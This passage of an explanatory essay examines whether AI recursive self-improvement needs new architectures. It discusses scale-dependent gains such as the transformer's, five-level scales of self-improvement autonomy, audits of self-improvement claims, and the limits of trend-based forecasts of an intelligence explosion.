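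Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes. Many of the inventions helped by about the same factor at every size. The big exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. This gain was scale-dependent, meaning that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. With it included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from that switch.

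Researchers can easily choose the wrong design from a small test if gains depend on scale. Suppose design A is twice as efficient as the standard network in a small test, and its advantage grows 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in computing power. Design B is four times as efficient as the standard network at every size. B would look better in the small test, but A would overtake it at about 30 times the computing power.

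| Computing power, relative to the small test | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 4 |

A loop such as autoresearch, with its five-minute tests, would keep B and discard A.

This is a problem for an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed supply of chips. If the largest gains appear only as computing power grows, AI researchers without more chips might find mostly the smaller ones. But the evidence doesn't rule out a design that would be far better at today's size. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from small networks to large ones, and one large example isn't enough to show that important architectures usually behave this way.

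### What anyone could have known in 2017

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate. Their best model scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous record. They also tried the design on analyzing the grammar of sentences and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They didn't predict that it would become the basis of AI systems that write software and help with AI research.

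"Attention Is All You Need" reported that the transformer beat the previous best translation score by two points. This was a good result, but a record on one task is little evidence of how a design will do on others. The training time was a better clue. Training the model to translate into French took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The transformer could process all the words of a training passage at once, so people who had many more chips could put them to use.

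The most informative test would have been to train LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and see whether the gap between them widened. OpenAI published such a comparison in 2020. LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later ones.

Even in 2017, such a test would have left a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a team had measured design A over a hundredfold range of computing power and estimated, to within 10%, how much its advantage grew with each tenfold increase. The team's forecast for a millionfold increase would have ranged from an 18-fold to a 59-fold advantage. The team would also have needed to foresee that companies would spend enough to reach that scale.

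The test also would not have measured everything that later made the transformer important. Much of its success came from pretraining on enormous amounts of general text, followed by reinforcement learning, and researchers worked out how to apply these methods to transformers only after 2017. An experiment on a design alone can't measure the part of its value that depends on later inventions.

AI may become better than people at spotting such designs. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Such systems would have more trouble recognising a design whose main advantage appears at a size nobody has tried, because they would have few past examples to learn from.

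### Five levels of self-improvement

Researchers can also assess a system by how much of its own improvement it carries out. In September 2026, Duan, Liu and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other Chinese institutions proposed a five-level scale in the preprint *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels.

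At the first level of self-improvement, an AI only carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, it also decides what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts to changes after people start using it. At the fifth level, it keeps improving the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to the system's successors.

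The post-training system in *A-Evolve-Training* fits the second level. It chose the data and settings, but people designed the loop, which did not redesign itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system that builds reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents while the underlying model stays fixed. Its developers place it at the first three levels and don't claim the fifth.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. Its later agents were better at editing code, including their own, which is a small part of what the fifth and highest level requires. But they worked on a fixed set of problems and didn't decide what experience to gather. A system can therefore meet some of the top level's requirements without meeting all the lower ones.

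The scale also does not measure a system's speed or describe its design. A program could rewrite its own improvement procedure every hour and get worse each time. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine belongs at the fifth level in theory, but nobody has been able to build one that finds useful rewrites.

UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, a summary of a Live Science article, reports that Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, doubts that the lower levels lead to the top one. He points out that systems have used feedback to improve their performance for decades, as in evolutionary computation, but considers it far more difficult to make an AI that does research on its own, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. Kayla Blomqvist, a researcher at Oxford, thinks the preprint may help people assess the technical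 difficulties and the risks, but is not a practical roadmap.

Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang, who gives two reasons why today's systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and the AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. It isn't clear that either problem lies in the network itself. A better scaffold or learning rule might fix both, or fixing them might require a new architecture.

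Another five-level scale, from *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and online search, bears more directly on architecture. It rates how independently AI worked on each part of the model's development. Experimentation and deployment reached the fourth level, at which AI plans and repeats work within goals that people set. The design of the network and the learning algorithm was at the second level, at which AI follows procedures that people have specified, and never got above the third. The team was rating its own project, but the ratings suggest that the work most likely to produce a new architecture is also some of the hardest to automate.

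### Evidence that the improvement process is getting better

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that an AI's autonomy is separate from the strength of the evidence for recursive self-improvement. A robot might choose all its own practice and become good at grasping cups without getting any better at learning new skills, in which case it would provide little evidence of recursive self-improvement.

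*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* covers 114 studies, 26 of which claim to have produced a better improvement procedure. Of those 26, 23 report some relevant comparison, but only four tested earlier and later procedures from the same starting system with the same budget.

In the audit, the strict version is called a swap test. If a system has changed its improvement procedure over ten rounds, researchers would apply the old and new procedures to separate copies of the original system, give each procedure 100 attempts, and test the results on fresh problems. If the old procedure raises the score from 20% to 30% and the new one raises it to 35%, the new procedure is probably better. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over many rounds and find that the advantage keeps growing.

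A good result may also be due to luck. Of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI, only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop, so the rest offer little evidence about whether the loop would work again.

Better scores can also have different causes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows this with a small program-repair task. The agent has to work out whether each of seven logical operators should be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3^7, or 2,187, possible programs. An agent that tries them in order needs 1,094 calls to the checker on average. An agent that remembers which inputs exposed earlier mistakes, and skips any program that would repeat them, needs about ten.

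The second agent makes far fewer calls, but both can solve the same problems. If the software lets an agent change only four of the operators, it can reach just 81 programs, and it can't find the other 2,106 however well it searches. Lu's experiment uses no neural network, so it doesn't identify the limits of real AI systems. But it shows why a rising benchmark score can't establish that a system has overcome a limit in its design, since the system may only have become faster at finding solutions it could already reach.

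### Why the claims resist testing

In a direct test, a company would build two architectures at full size, give them equal numbers of chips, and let each produce several generations of successors. But each generation could take months, and the company would have to use half its best chips on a design it expected to perform worse. A cheaper test with small networks might miss gains that depend on scale.

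Benchmarks require even fewer resources, but they become less useful over time, and the most important abilities are the hardest to test. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks in four levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. A realistic test of strategy would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and if they were published, the next models might be trained on them.

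Full automation requires AI to reach the top rung, but Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on that rung until shortly before full automation arrives. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. This is a sensible partial solution, but the last step could take much more or less time than the earlier ones.

The meaning of "architecture" also shifts during arguments. A critic who says that transformers can't produce a singularity may mean the network alone. If a transformer then succeeds with a memory system, a program checker and a thousand copies of itself, the critic can call this a new architecture, while a supporter can call it a transformer with better tools. A claim is testable only if it specifies beforehand which parts of the system may change.

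When a new design fails in a small experiment, its inventors can also say that it would work with more computing power. This is sometimes true, as the transformer shows, but the same defence could protect a bad design indefinitely. A fair prediction would state how much computing power the new design should need to overtake the old one. In the earlier example, A should overtake B at about 30 times the computing power of the first test. If A were still behind at 1,000 times, its inventors would have to give up the claim or explain what was wrong with their estimate.

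The CSET workshop found similar difficulties in the wider debate. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025, people who expected slow progress concluded that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. When AI automates more research tasks, the second group sees a sign that an intelligence explosion is approaching, and the first thinks AI is using up the easy tasks before progress stalls. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain evidence that seems to go against it.

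### Whether a forecast needs a blueprint

People who forecast rapid progress can reply that they don't need to know the design. Trends often continue because someone invents whatever is needed. *AI 2027*, for example, bases much of its forecast on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Toner and colleagues also find this measure unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts, because it has risen fairly steadily.

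Computer chips offer the best-known support for this reply. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. He had no blueprint for the chips of 2005, but a long series of inventions kept the number growing exponentially for decades, although more slowly than he first expected.

But the speed at which chips carry out each step had also grown exponentially for decades, until the trend largely stopped around 2005 because faster chips got too hot. In 2000, someone who looked only at the two curves would have had little reason to trust one more than the other. An engineer who understood how chips produce heat had a better chance of predicting which would continue. A forecaster doesn't need a full blueprint, but some knowledge of the mechanism helps to show which trends will last.

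The record in AI is also mixed. Training became steadily more efficient, on average, while the field moved from LSTMs to transformers, and a forecaster could have extended that trend without predicting the change. However, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could explain to the transformer. The trend could therefore have looked very different if the transformer had been invented five years later, whereas a trend built from hundreds of small inventions can continue even if any one of them fails.

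Unforeseen inventions can also make a forecast too cautious. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress. This supports the forecasters' view that missing pieces tend to be found, but it weakens the idea that the trend can be used to predict when they will be found.

These errors may be tolerable in a forecast of what AI will be able to do in a year or two. Extending a trend is often the best method available, as long as spending on chips and research keeps growing as it did while the trend formed. OpenAI can aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 without knowing every method it will use.

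A forecast of an intelligence explosion needs more than this, because it predicts that the trend will change. The existing data comes from a period when people directed the research, so it can't show how quickly AI would improve after taking over that work. The speed depends on whether the AI can choose good experiments, how large those experiments must be, and how long each successor takes to train. All three depend on the design, and the forecaster has to make assumptions about them that go beyond the trend.
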